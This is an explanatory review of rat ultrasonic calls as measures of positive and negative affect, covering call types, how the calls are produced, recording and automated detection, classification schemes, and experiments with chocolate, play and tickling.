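# Rat ultrasonic calls as a measure of positive and negative feeling

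## The calls, and what it takes to read feeling from them

Rat ultrasonic calls are vocalizations pitched above about 20 kHz (20,000 cycles a second), roughly the upper limit of human hearing. Rats make them throughout life, starting the day after birth, mostly during important events such as losing the nest as a pup, encountering a cat, wrestling with another juvenile or waiting for food. Adults have two main kinds of call. Long calls of nearly constant pitch, around 22 kHz, are associated with predators, electric shocks and lost fights, while short calls around 50 kHz are associated with play, mating and the expectation of reward. Because this division seems to closely match one between bad and good experiences, many laboratories now record the calls to judge how a rat is faring.

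The zoologist John Anderson reported in 1954 that laboratory rats produce ultrasound. *Ultrasonic vocalizations as a tool for research on emotion and motivation*, by Wöhr and Schwarting, says he had detected calls at about 23 to 28 kHz from adults kept alone. In 1956 Zippelius and Schleidt found that infant mice call when separated from their mother and litter, and gave the sounds a German name that translates as "whistles of loneliness". They also saw that mothers left the nest to fetch calling pups but did not fetch anaesthetised ones, which were silent. So researchers had two ideas about these calls almost from the start, that they express feeling and that they signal to other animals.

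Systematic work on rats began in the late 1960s, with Noirot's studies of infants and Sewell's of adults. Sewell heard a wide variety of calls in many settings. According to *Ultrasonic Vocalizations by Adult Rats (Rattus norvegicus)*, however, later researchers concentrated on a few settings, especially fights between males and sexual encounters. By the mid-1970s, researchers had published descriptions of both the low-frequency and high-frequency adult calls.

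Very high sounds suit a small prey animal that lives in burrows. They are directional, so a nearby rat can locate the caller, and they fade quickly with distance and around obstacles. *Communication of adult rats by ultrasonic vocalization* (2009) notes that predators are also less likely to detect them. People need equipment to hear the calls, traditionally a bat detector, which lowers the sound into the audible range.

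The table lists the main families of calls. Most of its figures come from a review by Boulanger-Bertolus and Mouly (2021), *Ultrasonic Vocalizations Emission across Development in Rats*, and the typical length of the 50-kHz calls comes from Wöhr and Schwarting.

| Family | Pitch | Duration | Usual setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pup isolation call ("40-kHz call") | 30 to over 100 kHz, with clusters near 40 and 66 kHz | about 200 milliseconds (ms) near 40 kHz; about 21 ms near 66 kHz | pup away from mother and nest, or cold |
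| 22-kHz call | 18–32 kHz, nearly constant | 300–3,400 ms, with a subtype under 300 ms | predator, shock, defeat, drug withdrawal; sometimes mating |
| Flat 50-kHz call | 35–80 kHz, nearly constant | typically 30–50 ms | contact with other rats or recent separation from them; some fights |
| Frequency-modulated (FM) 50-kHz call | 35–80 kHz, with trills, slides or jumps | typically 30–50 ms | play, mating, tickling, expected reward |

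The frequencies in the call names are not exact, and a "22-kHz" call may well be at 30 kHz. The "40-kHz" label for pup calls fits least well, and it stuck mainly because early researchers filtered their recordings to a narrow band around that frequency. Pup calls also show the need for caution in reading feeling from sound. Anxiety-reducing drugs make isolated pups call less, which suggests distress. But isolated pups under a week old hardly call if the experimenter keeps them as warm as the nest, so much of the calling at that age looks like a response to cold. Boulanger-Bertolus and Mouly consider the usual term, "distress calls", an oversimplification.

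### How a rat makes the sound

A rat's audible squeak comes from vibrating vocal folds, as the human voice does, and has many overtones. Its ultrasonic calls are nearly pure tones, made without vibrating the folds. In the early 1970s Roberts had rats breathe light gases and found that the pitch of their ultrasonic calls changed drastically, while that of their audible calls did not. A whistle should behave this way, because the gas itself oscillates and no vibrating tissue sets the pitch.

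*Understanding pup affective state through ethologically significant ultrasonic vocalization frequency* (Boulanger-Bertolus, Rincón-Cortés and colleagues, 2017) describes how a rat makes an ultrasonic call. The rat breathes in, its larynx stiffens, and its vocal folds press together, leaving only a small gap. Its abdominal muscles then contract sharply and force air out through the gap, and the jet of air whistles.

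Researchers have disagreed about where the jet strikes. Riede's group argued that it hits a small ridge in the larynx, the alar edge, and that a pouch beside the ridge acts as a resonator. Håkansson, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aerodynamics and motor control of ultrasonic vocalizations for social communication*, tested this by blowing air through larynges removed from rats. All ten whistled, at 25 to 61 kHz, when the vocal folds were pressed together, but only one did when the folds were apart. From the pitch and the airflow, they calculated how long the jet would have to be under each theory. The ridge theory required a jet of 0.46 mm, too short to reach a ridge 0.72 mm away. They also plugged the pouch with an aluminium ball, and six of seven rat larynges kept whistling at much the same pitch. Their results favour a jet that hits the inner wall of the thyroid cartilage, which forms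 the Adam's apple in people.

Some of these mechanics affect how the calls should be interpreted. Pitch falls as the distance from gap to wall grows, so a bigger rat has lower calls whatever its mood. A whistle of this type also jumps between pitches automatically, so physics may determine the size of a "step" in an FM call, with the rat controlling at most its timing. A long 22-kHz call lasts about as long as the exhalation that produces it, so the need to breathe in again probably limits its length.

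*A brainstem circuit for phonation and volume control in mice* places the motor neurons that control the larynx in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, and those that control the abdominal muscles in the spinal cord. A chain of neurons, muscles and moving air connects a rat's state to the microphone, and a break anywhere in it would silence the rat without changing that state.

### Affect, valence and arousal

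Affect is a state that is good or bad for the animal. Paul and Mendl (2025), in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, define it in terms an experimenter can use. A reward is anything an animal will work to get, and a punisher is anything it will work to escape or avoid. Rewards and the absence of punishers induce positive affect, while punishers and the absence of rewards induce negative affect. Predictions of these events induce affect in the same way.

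Valence is whether the animal's state is positive or negative. Arousal is how activated the animal is, and it varies separately from valence. Food arriving is positive with high arousal, and avoiding danger is positive with low arousal. A shock is negative with high arousal, and losing a reward is negative with low arousal. A measure that registers only arousal can't distinguish the food from the shock.

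The definition does not require the rat to consciously feel anything. Paul and Mendl use the word "feelings" only for conscious experience, and they argue that an affective state could ready the body for flight or make choices more cautious without being felt. Researchers disagree about whether rats also feel such states. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who championed the 50-kHz call as a kind of laughter, held that all mammals experience the deep brain processes behind emotional behaviour. Joseph LeDoux, also a neuroscientist, prefers to speak of "survival circuits" and to reserve "emotion" for people. Most animals tend to count as conscious under theories that place consciousness deeper in the brain, but not under those that require particular mechanisms in the cortex.

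The vocabulary of welfare research can obscure the difference between detecting affect and showing that it is felt. Mason (2026), in *Assessing laboratory animal welfare*, defines welfare as an animal's subjective affective states and accepts that these can only ever be inferred. Even if a call tracked affect perfectly, it would support a claim about welfare in this sense only if we also assumed that the rat feels that affect, and better recordings do not establish this.

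### Three readings of a call

If a rat makes fifty short calls in a minute, the calls might express positive or negative feeling, result from arousal or movement, or serve as messages to other rats.

The evidence that calls reflect valence comes from the situations in which rats make them. Rats give FM calls in situations they will work to reach, such as play and sex, and 22-kHz calls in situations they will work to escape. Brudzynski (2021), in *Biological Functions of Rat Ultrasonic Vocalizations, Arousal Mechanisms, and Call Initiation*, argues that every call expresses emotional arousal that begins in the brainstem, and that this arousal comes in two opposed kinds, aversive and appetitive, which cannot occur together. If that is right, the type of call reveals the valence, though a content but drowsy rat might still be silent.

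On the arousal reading, the calls reflect how aroused a rat is, not whether its feeling is positive or negative. Rats make 50-kHz calls during play, mating and tickling, but also during fighting, and all four are vigorous. Takahashi, Kashino and Hironaka (2010), in *Structure of Rat Ultrasonic Vocalizations and Its Relevance to Behavior*, recorded pairs of rats in ordinary housing and found clusters of calls near 25, 40 and 60 kHz that corresponded roughly to fighting, feeding and moving about. Blumberg had already gone further in 1992, when he argued that the short calls of small rodents are by-products of locomotion, produced as the forepaws hit the ground and air is squeezed from the lungs.

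*Rats Synchronize Locomotion with Ultrasonic Vocalizations at the Subsecond Time Scale* (Laplagne and Costa, 2016) provides the best evidence both for the link between calling and movement and against Blumberg's account of it. Laplagne and Costa tested eight male rats in pairs, with one rat in each half of a divided arena, where the two could hear and smell each other across a 25-cm gap. Each rat averaged about 1,500 calls in a 15-minute session, all of the 50-kHz family, and called more the faster it ran. But calling rose about 140 ms before running speed did, too early for the impact of the paws to be the cause. Rats also sometimes called while still or ran without calling. At the same speed, they called more with another rat across the gap than when alone.

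So running does not physically force the calls out, but calling still correlates with speed. This complicates using the calls to measure pleasure, because most things that please a rat also make it move. The correlation differs by type of call. Trills showed no reliable relation to speed, whereas step calls increased sharply at the fastest speeds. In the same rats, 22-kHz calls provoked by the scent of a cat did not increase with speed.

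The extra calling in company supports the view that the calls are messages. Brudzynski regards flat calls as contact calls, which maintain social bonds, and that would explain why a rat left alone in its home cage gives 50-kHz calls after someone removes its companion. A purely valence-based account would have to treat losing a companion as pleasant. Alarm calls may also depend on an audience. Blanchard and colleagues found in 1991 that rats gave 22-kHz calls at the sight of a cat only when other rats were present. However, Wöhr and Schwarting did not find such an audience effect under standardised laboratory conditions, and *Observational Fear Learning in Rats* notes that recorded 22-kHz calls have only modest effects on rats that hear them. Laplagne and Costa review experiments in which surgically silencing one member of a mating pair had little consistent effect on sexual behaviour.

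These readings can all be partly true. Human laughter, for example, expresses amusement, takes some energy and is more common in company. But the readings predict different things in some cases, and a fight is one of the more useful ones for comparing them. Arousal is high, another rat is present, and the experience is bad, at least for the loser. The arousal and message readings both predict 50-kHz calls during a fight, while the valence reading predicts none, and rats do make them. Paul and Mendl describe these calls as flat, which is why defenders of the valence reading now rely mostly on FM calls.

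### When a call counts as evidence

A read-out is an observable output from which someone infers a hidden state. A useful read-out should occur when the state is present and not when it is absent. A call's *sensitivity* is the proportion of cases with the state in which the call occurs, and its *specificity* is the proportion of cases without the state in which the call does not occur. The call should also change when an experimenter changes the state, and agree with other measures of that state.

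Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires already knowing which rats are in the state, and in practice researchers infer this from the situation. A shocked rat, for example, is presumed to feel bad. Mason lists five ways to validate an indicator: looking for signs that accompany the same state in people who report it, exposing animals to things they avoid, exposing them to things that would have threatened their ancestors' survival or reproduction, giving drugs that alter affect, and comparing the indicator with ones already validated. Each method relies on its own assumption, and these are unlikely to all fail together, so an indicator deserves more confidence the more of these tests it passes. Drugs pose an additional problem for rat calls, because one that weakened the breathing muscles would abolish 22-kHz calls without reducing fear. Agreement between measures can also mislead,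 since call rate and speed of approach might rise together only because both increase with arousal.

In practice, sensitivity is well below 100%. In *Sounding the Alarm*, Laine, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) trained rats to associate a cue with a shock, and 25% of the males and 45% of the females never gave an alarm call. If all the trained rats were in a negative state, the sensitivity of the 22-kHz call was 75% in males and 55% in females. Specificity is also imperfect, and pitch alone does not show whether a rat's feeling is positive or negative. In *Male rats emit aversive 44-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations during prolonged Pavlovian fear conditioning*, Olszyński, Polowy and colleagues (2024) recorded calls in a frightening situation at a pitch typical of pleasant calls.

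The *likelihood ratio* combines the two figures into a measure of how much a call should change one's mind. It is the probability of the call if the state is present, divided by the probability of the call if the state is absent:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{call} \mid \text{state})}{P(\text{call} \mid \text{no state})} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1 - \text{specificity}}$$

If 5% of undisturbed males also give a 22-kHz call, a figure used only for illustration, then the 75% for males gives a ratio of 0.75/0.05 = 15. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a male was in a negative state should, on hearing the call, move to odds of 15 to 1, or about 94%. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 9 should move to 15 to 9, or about 63%.

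Silence is weak evidence that a rat is at ease. Its likelihood ratio is 0.25/0.95, or about 0.26, which lowers an even chance that the rat is not at ease to 21%. For females, if the same 5% call when at ease, silence lowers an even chance only to 32%.

The ratio also depends on what counts as "no state". Suppose 80% of playing rats give 50-kHz calls, compared with 10% of resting rats and 60% of fighting rats. The ratio is 8 when play is compared with rest, so the calls look like a good sign of a positive state, but it falls to 1.3 when play is compared with fighting, which makes them almost worthless as a sign. An experiment that compares tickled rats with rats sitting quietly in a cage can give a ratio of 8 even if the calls reflect only arousal.

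## Recording the calls and sorting them into types

Researchers have to record a call, find it among other noises and decide what type it is before they can interpret it. Their choices at each step change how many calls a study reports and can reverse its result.

### From microphone to picture

Ultrasound fades quickly, so the microphone has to be close to the rat. It must also respond to frequencies far above those of speech and music. In *Identification and pharmacological characterization of multiple call categories within the rich repertoire*, Wright (2013) fixed microphones with a range of 15 to 125 kHz in the roofs of the test chambers, 15 to 30 cm from the animals, and lined the surrounding compartments with acoustic foam.

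A computer stores the microphone's signal as a series of separate measurements, or samples. To recover a tone, it needs more than two samples for each cycle of the sound:

$$f_s > 2f_{\max}$$

The sampling rate, $f_s$, must be more than twice the highest frequency of interest, $f_{\max}$. Recording an 80-kHz call therefore takes more than 160,000 samples a second. A music CD holds 44,100 samples a second, too few for anything above about 22 kHz. Wright recorded at 200,000 samples a second, and the recordings of rat pups in *In-depth behavioral characterization of a rat model of Schaaf-Yang syndrome* used 250,000.

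Besides losing the highest calls, sampling too slowly can add false, lower ones. A tone above half the sampling rate reappears at a lower pitch, an effect called aliasing. If the tone lies between half the sampling rate and the full rate, the false pitch is $f_s - f$, the sampling rate minus the tone's true frequency. At 100,000 samples a second, a 78-kHz call would show up at 22 kHz, the pitch of an alarm call, though its short duration might reveal the error. Wright guarded against this with a filter that removed the highest frequencies before the computer sampled the signal.

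Software then turns the samples into a spectrogram, a picture with time along the bottom, pitch up the side and loudness as shading. It cuts the signal into short, overlapping windows and uses a Fourier transform to work out how much of each frequency every window contains. With $N$ samples per window and a sampling rate of $f_s$, each window lasts $N/f_s$ seconds and the spectrogram can separate pitches about $f_s/N$ apart. Wright used windows of 512 samples, each lasting 2.56 ms, which gave pitch steps of 390 Hz. Successive windows overlapped by 75%, so a new column began every 0.64 ms.

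A spectrogram that separates pitches more finely shows less detail in time. Windows of 4,096 samples would separate pitches only 49 Hz apart, but each would last 20 ms. A trill rises and falls about once every 15 ms, so its oscillations would blur together. Researchers who relied on older bat detectors had no spectrograms, so they could count calls but learned little about their shape.

### Finding the calls

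Wright marked the beginning and end of every call by hand. A rat given the stimulant amphetamine typically made over 1,000 calls in 20 minutes, and an experiment with several test days produced tens of thousands. To finish in a reasonable time, Wright analysed only selected minutes of most recordings, which left up to 85% of the recorded calls unexamined.

Kevin Coffey and Russell Marx wrote the program DeepSqueak to automate this work. According to the University of Washington's *'DeepSqueak' helps researchers decode rodent chatter*, the program converts sound into an image and searches it for calls using the kind of neural network that engineers had developed to recognise objects for self-driving cars. Coffey and Marx trained it on labelled examples of calls and of noise. Coffey explains in American University's *DeepSqueak* (2019) that a moving rat makes plenty of noise spread across many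 frequencies, which easily caused errors in earlier programs.

DeepSqueak marks each suspected call on the spectrogram and measures features such as its length, pitch and loudness. The user chooses the frequency range to search and how strict the detector should be. *Deep learning algorithms reveal increased social activity in rats* searched for 50-kHz and 22-kHz calls in separate passes.

How well DeepSqueak works depends on the calls and the settings. *A Subtype of Ultrasonic Vocalizations during Palatable Food Consumption in Rats* (Murata, Ikedo and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSqueak detected 439 of the 443 trills found by eye in 30 recording sessions. It did less well in *TrackUSF, a novel tool for automated ultrasonic vocalization analysis*. There the default setting for tonality, a measure of how far a sound concentrates at one pitch, gave poor results, so the researchers halved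 it. Even then, about 10% of the program's detections merged separate calls into one. If each of those detections contained three calls, 1,000 detections would represent 1,200 calls. Merging is likely to be most common when calls follow each other closely, so the undercount could be largest in the rats that call fastest.

Counting calls requires a rule for where one call ends and the next begins, even if the detector makes no errors. Wright treated sounds separated by up to 20 ms as a single call. A laboratory that set a shorter maximum gap would report more calls from the same recording.

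People therefore still check the results. In the study by Murata and colleagues, trained raters inspected every detection on the spectrogram and listened to it, slowed down if necessary. They threw out the sounds of movement and drinking, and set aside 22-kHz calls, which were not part of the study. Checking detections removes false ones, but finding calls that the program missed requires searching the original recording, as Murata and colleagues did for trills.

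### Fourteen subtypes, or four, or two

Duration and pitch are usually enough to tell a long 22-kHz call from a 50-kHz call. Researchers sort 50-kHz calls into subtypes mostly by shape. Wright, Gourdon and Clarke published the most detailed scheme in common use in 2010. They defined its 14 subtypes after examining more than 20,000 spectrograms from male rats, alone or in pairs, with and without amphetamine.

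| Subtype | Shape on the spectrogram |
|---|---|
| Flat | nearly constant pitch above 30 kHz, with an average slope of less than 0.2 kHz per ms up or down |
| Upward ramp | steady rise of at least 0.2 kHz per ms |
| Downward ramp | steady fall of at least 0.2 kHz per ms |
| Short | lasts less than 12 ms |
| Inverted-U | a rise and then a fall, each of at least 5 kHz |
| Complex | two or more changes of direction, each of at least 3 kHz |
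| Step up | sudden jump to a higher pitch |
| Step down | sudden jump to a lower pitch |
| Multi-step | two or more sudden jumps |
| Split | middle part drops to a lower pitch and has an overtone |
| Trill | rapid oscillation, about 15 ms per cycle |
| Flat/trill | a trill with a non-oscillating stretch of at least 10 ms at one or both ends |
| Trill with jumps | a trill with one or more higher-pitched parts |
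| Composite | any other combination of two or more subtypes |

Trills made up 29% of the calls, flat/trill combinations 16%, flat calls 14% and split calls 0.5%. About 7% of calls were too unclear to classify, and another 1% fitted none of the descriptions.

Wright and a trained student independently sorted the same 500 calls by these rules and agreed on 96% of them. To check that the subtypes are genuine calls, Wright cut the nerves that control the larynx in ten rats. Before the operation, these rats made between 43 and 113 calls a minute under amphetamine. Afterwards, six fell silent and the other four averaged about four calls a minute. Every subtype declined significantly except split calls and downward ramps, which were too rare to test properly.

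Neither result shows that the 14 subtypes mean 14 different things to a rat. The subtypes put boundaries between calls that vary continuously. A 30-ms call that rises by 5 kHz counts as flat, for example, while one that rises by 7 kHz counts as an upward ramp, and it is not obvious why a rat would treat them differently. Wright suggested that the categories might be too broad and hide subtler differences, but also that there might be too many of them, since several contain trills.

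Having many categories also raises the risk of false positives. If a drug had no effect and a researcher ran an independent test on each of the 14 subtypes at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive would be $1-0.95^{14}$, or about 51%. Wright found effects on rare subtypes that did not recur at other doses or with similar drugs, and largely disregarded them as probable false positives.

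Other researchers use simpler schemes. *Response Calls Evoked by Playback of Natural 50-kHz Ultrasonic Vocalizations in Rats* describes a common division into flat, step, trill and mixed calls. Many studies distinguish only flat from FM calls, and *Biological and Acoustic Sex Differences in Rat Ultrasonic Vocalization* finds no consensus on the subcategories. Takahashi and colleagues grouped calls by pitch and duration instead of detailed shape. Merging categories can hide an effect. A study that counted only flat and FM calls would group inverted-U calls with trills, and could miss a rise in one if the other fell.

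Shared recordings would let researchers test competing classification schemes on the same sounds. Cahill, Ey and Torquet (2026), in *Can you squeak up, please?*, describe mouseTube, an open database of rodent calls. It grew out of hundreds of recordings Ey had gathered from mice with genetic variants linked to autism. The idea of sharing the collection emerged in 2012, and Torquet proposed a way to organise the recordings with information about how each was made. Cahill and colleagues hope that researchers can use such collections to compare strains or situations without testing more animals. Many recordings remain harder to obtain. Murata and colleagues, for instance, offer theirs on request.

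### Noise, unknown callers and inflated samples

Laboratories contain much background ultrasound, which can contaminate a recording and may also affect the rats. In *Presence of ultrasonic noise in the housing colony affects behavior and physiology*, Bigelow, Pope and Sohasky (2026) exposed rats for two weeks to a 40-kHz sound, to lower-pitched noise or to no added noise. The rats in the ultrasound group spent more time in the centre of an open arena, which researchers usually interpret as a sign of low anxiety, but less time on the open arms of a raised maze, which usually suggests high anxiety. The sound therefore changed their behaviour, but it is unclear whether it made them more anxious. A 40-kHz hum would also fall within the range of flat calls. Recording an empty cage is a simple way to check for background sound.

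It can also be hard to tell which rat is calling when two share a cage. Researchers often test rats in pairs because company makes them call more. In Wright's experiment, undrugged rats in pairs made about twice as many calls per animal as rats alone. But Wright got that figure by dividing each pair's total by two, and one rat in a pair might have made nearly all the calls.

When two rats are recorded together, surgically silencing one would identify the other as the caller, but the operation disrupts normal social behaviour, and rats also call in reply to each other. Several microphones could locate the caller from differences in when the sound reaches each one. If the rats are 10 cm apart, however, those differences are at most about 0.3 ms, and echoes from the cage walls complicate the calculation. Wright considered recording the activity of each rat's larynx muscles more promising, although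 this requires implanting electrodes.

Treating every call as a separate piece of evidence is an easy mistake to make. *Adult rat ultrasonic vocalizations and reward* describes a cocaine experiment in which 12 rats made just over 1,200 22-kHz calls, 767 of them from a single rat. An average over all the calls would mostly describe that one animal. Calls from the same rat also resemble each other. Wright found that rats differed consistently in how often they called, which subtypes they favoured and how their calls sounded.

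A standard formula shows how much this matters when estimating an average, such as the typical pitch of a call. If $n$ calls come from groups of $m$ calls each, the sample is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent calls, where $\rho$ is the proportion of the variation that lies between groups. Murata and colleagues analysed 7,909 calls from ten pairs of rats, or about 791 per pair. If 10% of the variation lay between pairs, a figure used only for illustration, those calls would carry about as much information as 99 independent ones.

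When Murata and colleagues treated each call as independent, all 11 acoustic features they measured differed significantly between calls made before and after the rats received chocolate. When they compared one median per pair instead, the differences in length, pitch, loudness and tonality remained significant, but some others did not.

### The chocolate experiment

Murata and colleagues were looking for a sign of pleasure they could record while a rat ate. The usual method is to squirt sweet liquid into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube and watch its face, which requires surgery and does not work with solid food.

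The researchers recorded male rats in pairs, in their home cages inside a soundproof box. The rats had pellets at all times except around the recordings, so they were not hungry. Ten pairs first had two sessions without chocolate. They were then given M&M's for three days in their usual surroundings to make the food familiar, and afterwards had three chocolate sessions. In each of these, the researchers recorded for ten minutes, put a jar with about 20 g of chocolate into the cage and recorded for another ten minutes.

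Over the three sessions, the pairs made 5,893 calls in the ten-minute periods before chocolate arrived and 2,016 in the periods after. The average fell by two thirds, from about 196 calls per pair per session to about 67. If the number of 50-kHz calls measured pleasure, the rats would seem to have enjoyed waiting for chocolate much more than eating it.

There are more plausible explanations. The rats kept still while they ate, and 50-kHz calling tends to increase with running speed. Wright's rats also called less as a 20-minute session went on, even without food. The rats may also have been excited beforehand because they had learned to expect chocolate. They called more, both before and after the jar arrived, than in the earlier sessions without chocolate. So whether chocolate appears to increase or reduce the total number of calls depends on the baseline.

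To find out whether the calls themselves had changed, Murata and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on the 11 acoustic features. The model multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $b_i$, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+\cdots+b_{11}x_{11})}}$$

The model assigns a call to the period after chocolate if the call scores above 0.5. As a check, the researchers trained another model on the same calls with the "before" and "after" labels randomly shuffled, which removed any real link between the calls and their labels.

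The real model was 82.5% accurate and the shuffled model was 83.1% accurate. The shuffled model assigned every call to the "before" period, and Murata and colleagues attribute its high accuracy to the larger number of "before" calls. But by their counts, labeling every call "before" would be correct for 5,893 of 7,909 calls, or 74.5%, so the accuracy figures do not match the data. Either way, the real model's accuracy is no evidence that it learned anything, because the shuffled model scored just as well without using the sounds.

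The area under the curve (AUC) is more informative. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen "after" call a higher score than a randomly chosen "before" call, so guessing gives 0.5 regardless of group sizes. The real model scored 0.78 and the shuffled one 0.51, so the calls did differ, though with a good deal of overlap. Part of the difference may have come from background noise rather than the calls themselves. Tonality was among the features the model relied on, and it rises when there is less background noise, which was the case when the rats sat still to eat.

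The researchers then tested the model on new animals, giving 11 pairs chocolate and another 11 pairs an empty jar. The model rarely assigned calls from the empty-jar group to the chocolate type, so it was not simply detecting that time had passed.

Murata and colleagues next looked at the calls that the model had most confidently linked to chocolate. Most were flat or inverted-U calls at around 40 kHz. They then sorted every call by eye as a 40-kHz flat call, a 40-kHz inverted-U call or something else. Their inverted-U call has the same shape as in Wright's scheme but must also have a main pitch of 30 to 50 kHz. Despite the 40-kHz label, these adult calls belong to the 50-kHz family and are not the isolation calls of pups.

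Both types were rare without chocolate and became common once the rats received it. In the original ten pairs, 97.2% of the inverted-U calls came within a second of one of the rats biting or chewing, compared with 49.0% of calls that were neither flat nor inverted-U. The figures for the new pairs were similar, at 96.6% and 39.6%. Total calling fell by two thirds, but a type of call closely tied to eating rose, and counting calls without sorting them would have missed this. Four of the 21 pairs that received chocolate never made the inverted-U call, so its absence does not show that rats dislike their food.

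### From eating to enjoyment

Rats make flat calls while eating ordinary food. To test whether the inverted-U calls they make while eating chocolate are just as common with ordinary food, Murata and colleagues gave eight more pairs chocolate in one two-hour session and standard chow in another, varying the order. The rats ate similar amounts of each but made significantly more inverted-U calls with chocolate. The numbers of flat calls and other types did not differ significantly. In a separate test, 15 of 16 rats preferred the chocolate.

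This is the strongest evidence that the inverted-U call is related to how much rats like the food. But chocolate and chow also differ in texture and in how rats chew them, and these calls occur almost entirely around biting and chewing. Rats may chew one food more than the other even when the weights are equal. Murata and colleagues propose varying the food's sweetness, fat and nutritional value. Keeping its texture the same would help to separate the effects of taste from those of biting and chewing.

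The researchers also gave naloxone, which blocks the brain's opioid receptors, to the 11 chocolate pairs from the second experiment. Opioids contribute to the pleasure of sweet tastes, so blocking the receptors should make a call that reflects this pleasure less common. The call did become less common, but the rats also ate much less chocolate. They started eating about as quickly as after an injection of salt water, which suggests that they could still move normally and wanted to try the food.

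Murata and colleagues divided the number of calls by the grams of chocolate eaten to account for the reduced eating. Naloxone still significantly lowered inverted-U calls per gram ($p = 0.008$), but the declines in flat calls ($p = 0.12$) and other calls ($p = 0.10$) were no longer significant. They conclude that reduced eating does not fully explain the drug's effect on inverted-U calls.

That correction assumes that calls increase in proportion to the amount eaten. Suppose a pair makes no inverted-U calls during its first gram of chocolate and ten during each gram after that. A pair that ate 4 g would make 30 calls, or 7.5 per gram, while a pair that ate 2 g would make ten, or 5 per gram. The second pair's rate would be a third lower only because it ate less.

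The different $p$-values also do not show that naloxone affected inverted-U calls more than flat calls, which would require comparing the two effects directly. Naloxone reduced calling before the chocolate arrived too, so it does not act only on enjoyment of food. Murata and colleagues acknowledge that the high dose might have acted on more than opioid receptors. Other opioid experiments give less support to a simple link between calls and pleasure, since Wright found that rewarding doses of morphine did not increase 50-kHz calls.

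In the University of Fukui's *What Can a Rat's Ultrasonic Call Tell Us About Food-Related Pleasure?* (2026), Murata suggested that rats "may be vocally expressing the enjoyment of eating" and that the calls could measure how much an animal enjoys its food. The paper is more cautious, allowing that some of the change in calling might reflect relief after a frustrating wait and leaving open whether the calls also signal good food to other rats. The recordings also don't identify which rat in a pair was calling, so a call within a second of one rat's bite might have come from the other.

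## Calls during play, tickling and reward

Adult rats called more while waiting for chocolate than while eating it, and young rats show a similar pattern with play. Play is a convenient example of a state presumed to be good, because young rats seek it out without being hungry or drugged. *Effects of reduced kinematic and social play experience on affective appraisal* describes the usual sequence. One rat goes for the nape of another's neck. The second rat swerves, leaps away or rolls onto its back. If it rolls over, the first rat holds it down, which researchers call a pin. The two then swap roles. Rats start to play like this at about 15 days old, play most at about 35 days and play less by sexual maturity.

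### Playing and waiting to play

Knutson, Burgdorf and Panksepp (1998), in *Anticipation of play elicits high-frequency ultrasonic vocalizations in young rats*, were the first to describe short calls of about 55 kHz during this kind of play. The calls correlated with and predicted the appetitive parts of play, in which one rat solicits play from another.

The researchers then separated pairs of rats with a screen. Pairs that had never played called less across the screen than pairs that were free to play. After a single play session, the separated pairs called more than the playing ones. Rats tested alone also called more in a chamber where they had played than in a familiar chamber where they had not. Rats called more when they had been deprived of play and less under bright light, which arouses them but which they dislike.

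These results are hard to explain by movement alone, since rats behind a screen cannot chase or wrestle each other. Even if the separated rats were calling to a partner they could not reach, that would not explain why one play session made such a difference, and the rats in the play chamber had no partner to call to. Bright light should increase calling if the calls reflect only arousal, but it may also have made the rats move less, so this result does not separate valence from movement.

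Researchers still use versions of this test. In *Cacna1c haploinsufficiency leads to pro-social 50-kHz ultrasonic communication deficits in rats*, Kisko, Braun and colleagues (2018) isolated rats for 24 hours, put one of them in a 35-cm-square arena for two minutes and then added an unfamiliar partner for five. They repeated this on three consecutive days to see whether rats called more during the wait as they gained experience. According to the review *Social Behavior and Ultrasonic Vocalizations in a Genetic Rat Model*, they do, which suggests that these calls reflect *wanting*, the drive to get a reward. Wanting differs from *liking*, the enjoyment of a reward once it arrives. A rat can want something more than it likes it, so calls made while waiting are not direct evidence of enjoyment.

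Rats may also call differently for different rewards. In *Rat 50 kHz Trill Calls*, Burke, Markovina and colleagues (2021) recorded males aged 30 to 40 days over seven days as they waited for either a play partner or food. Other groups controlled for isolation and food deprivation. Rats expecting play called more, and made more trills and trills with jumps. Rats expecting food showed no significant increase in any type of call, perhaps because they were so young. If trills mostly mark the expectation of company, a lack of them would be weak evidence of how a rat feels about food.

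### How to tickle a rat

When two rats play, it is hard to tell which one is calling. Tickling solves this by replacing one rat with an experimenter's hand.

1. The experimenter first gets the rat used to the test arena. Bombail, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Refinement of tickling protocols to improve positive animal welfare in laboratory rats*, gave cage mates two five-minute visits together one day and two visits alone the next, because fear of a new place inhibits play.
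2. On the test day, the rat spends 15 seconds in the arena untouched.
3. The experimenter tickles it for 15 seconds with quick, firm finger movements, starting at the nape as a playing rat would.
4. Towards the end of this period, the experimenter turns the rat onto its back, holds it there gently and tickles its belly.
5. The experimenter lets go and waits 15 seconds before starting again. Four cycles take two minutes, and most experiments repeat the session daily.

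A rat that calls during pauses in tickling, when nobody is touching it, is not simply responding to touch and may be expecting more tickling.

*Laughing Rats?* (Panksepp and Burgdorf, 2010), a reprint of a 1999 paper, describes the first tickling experiments. The researchers tickled 31 young rats on different parts of the body. Tickling the front of the back produced more calls than tickling the rear, and tickling the whole body, with repeated pins, produced the most. The researchers varied whether the front or the rear came first, but the whole-body tickling always came last, so some of the extra calls could have come from the rats growing more excited as the test went on. The listener counted calls with a bat detector, so the totals combine trills with flat calls.

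Four things strongly affect how much a tickled rat calls.

Panksepp and Burgdorf compared six males aged 17 days with six aged seven to nine months. The young rats averaged 48 calls in 15 seconds of tickling and the old ones 15. Between bouts of tickling, the young rats still averaged about 23 calls, while the old rats averaged fewer than one. Some animals over two months old seriously resisted being tickled.

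In *50-kHz chirping (laughter?) in response to conditioned and unconditioned tickle-induced reward*, Panksepp and Burgdorf (2000) found that rats living alone called much more than rats living with other rats. When the researchers swapped the rats' housing, their calling gradually changed to match their new housing. Many laboratories keep rats alone to get more calls, but their results then describe animals deprived of company, whose only playmate may be a human hand.

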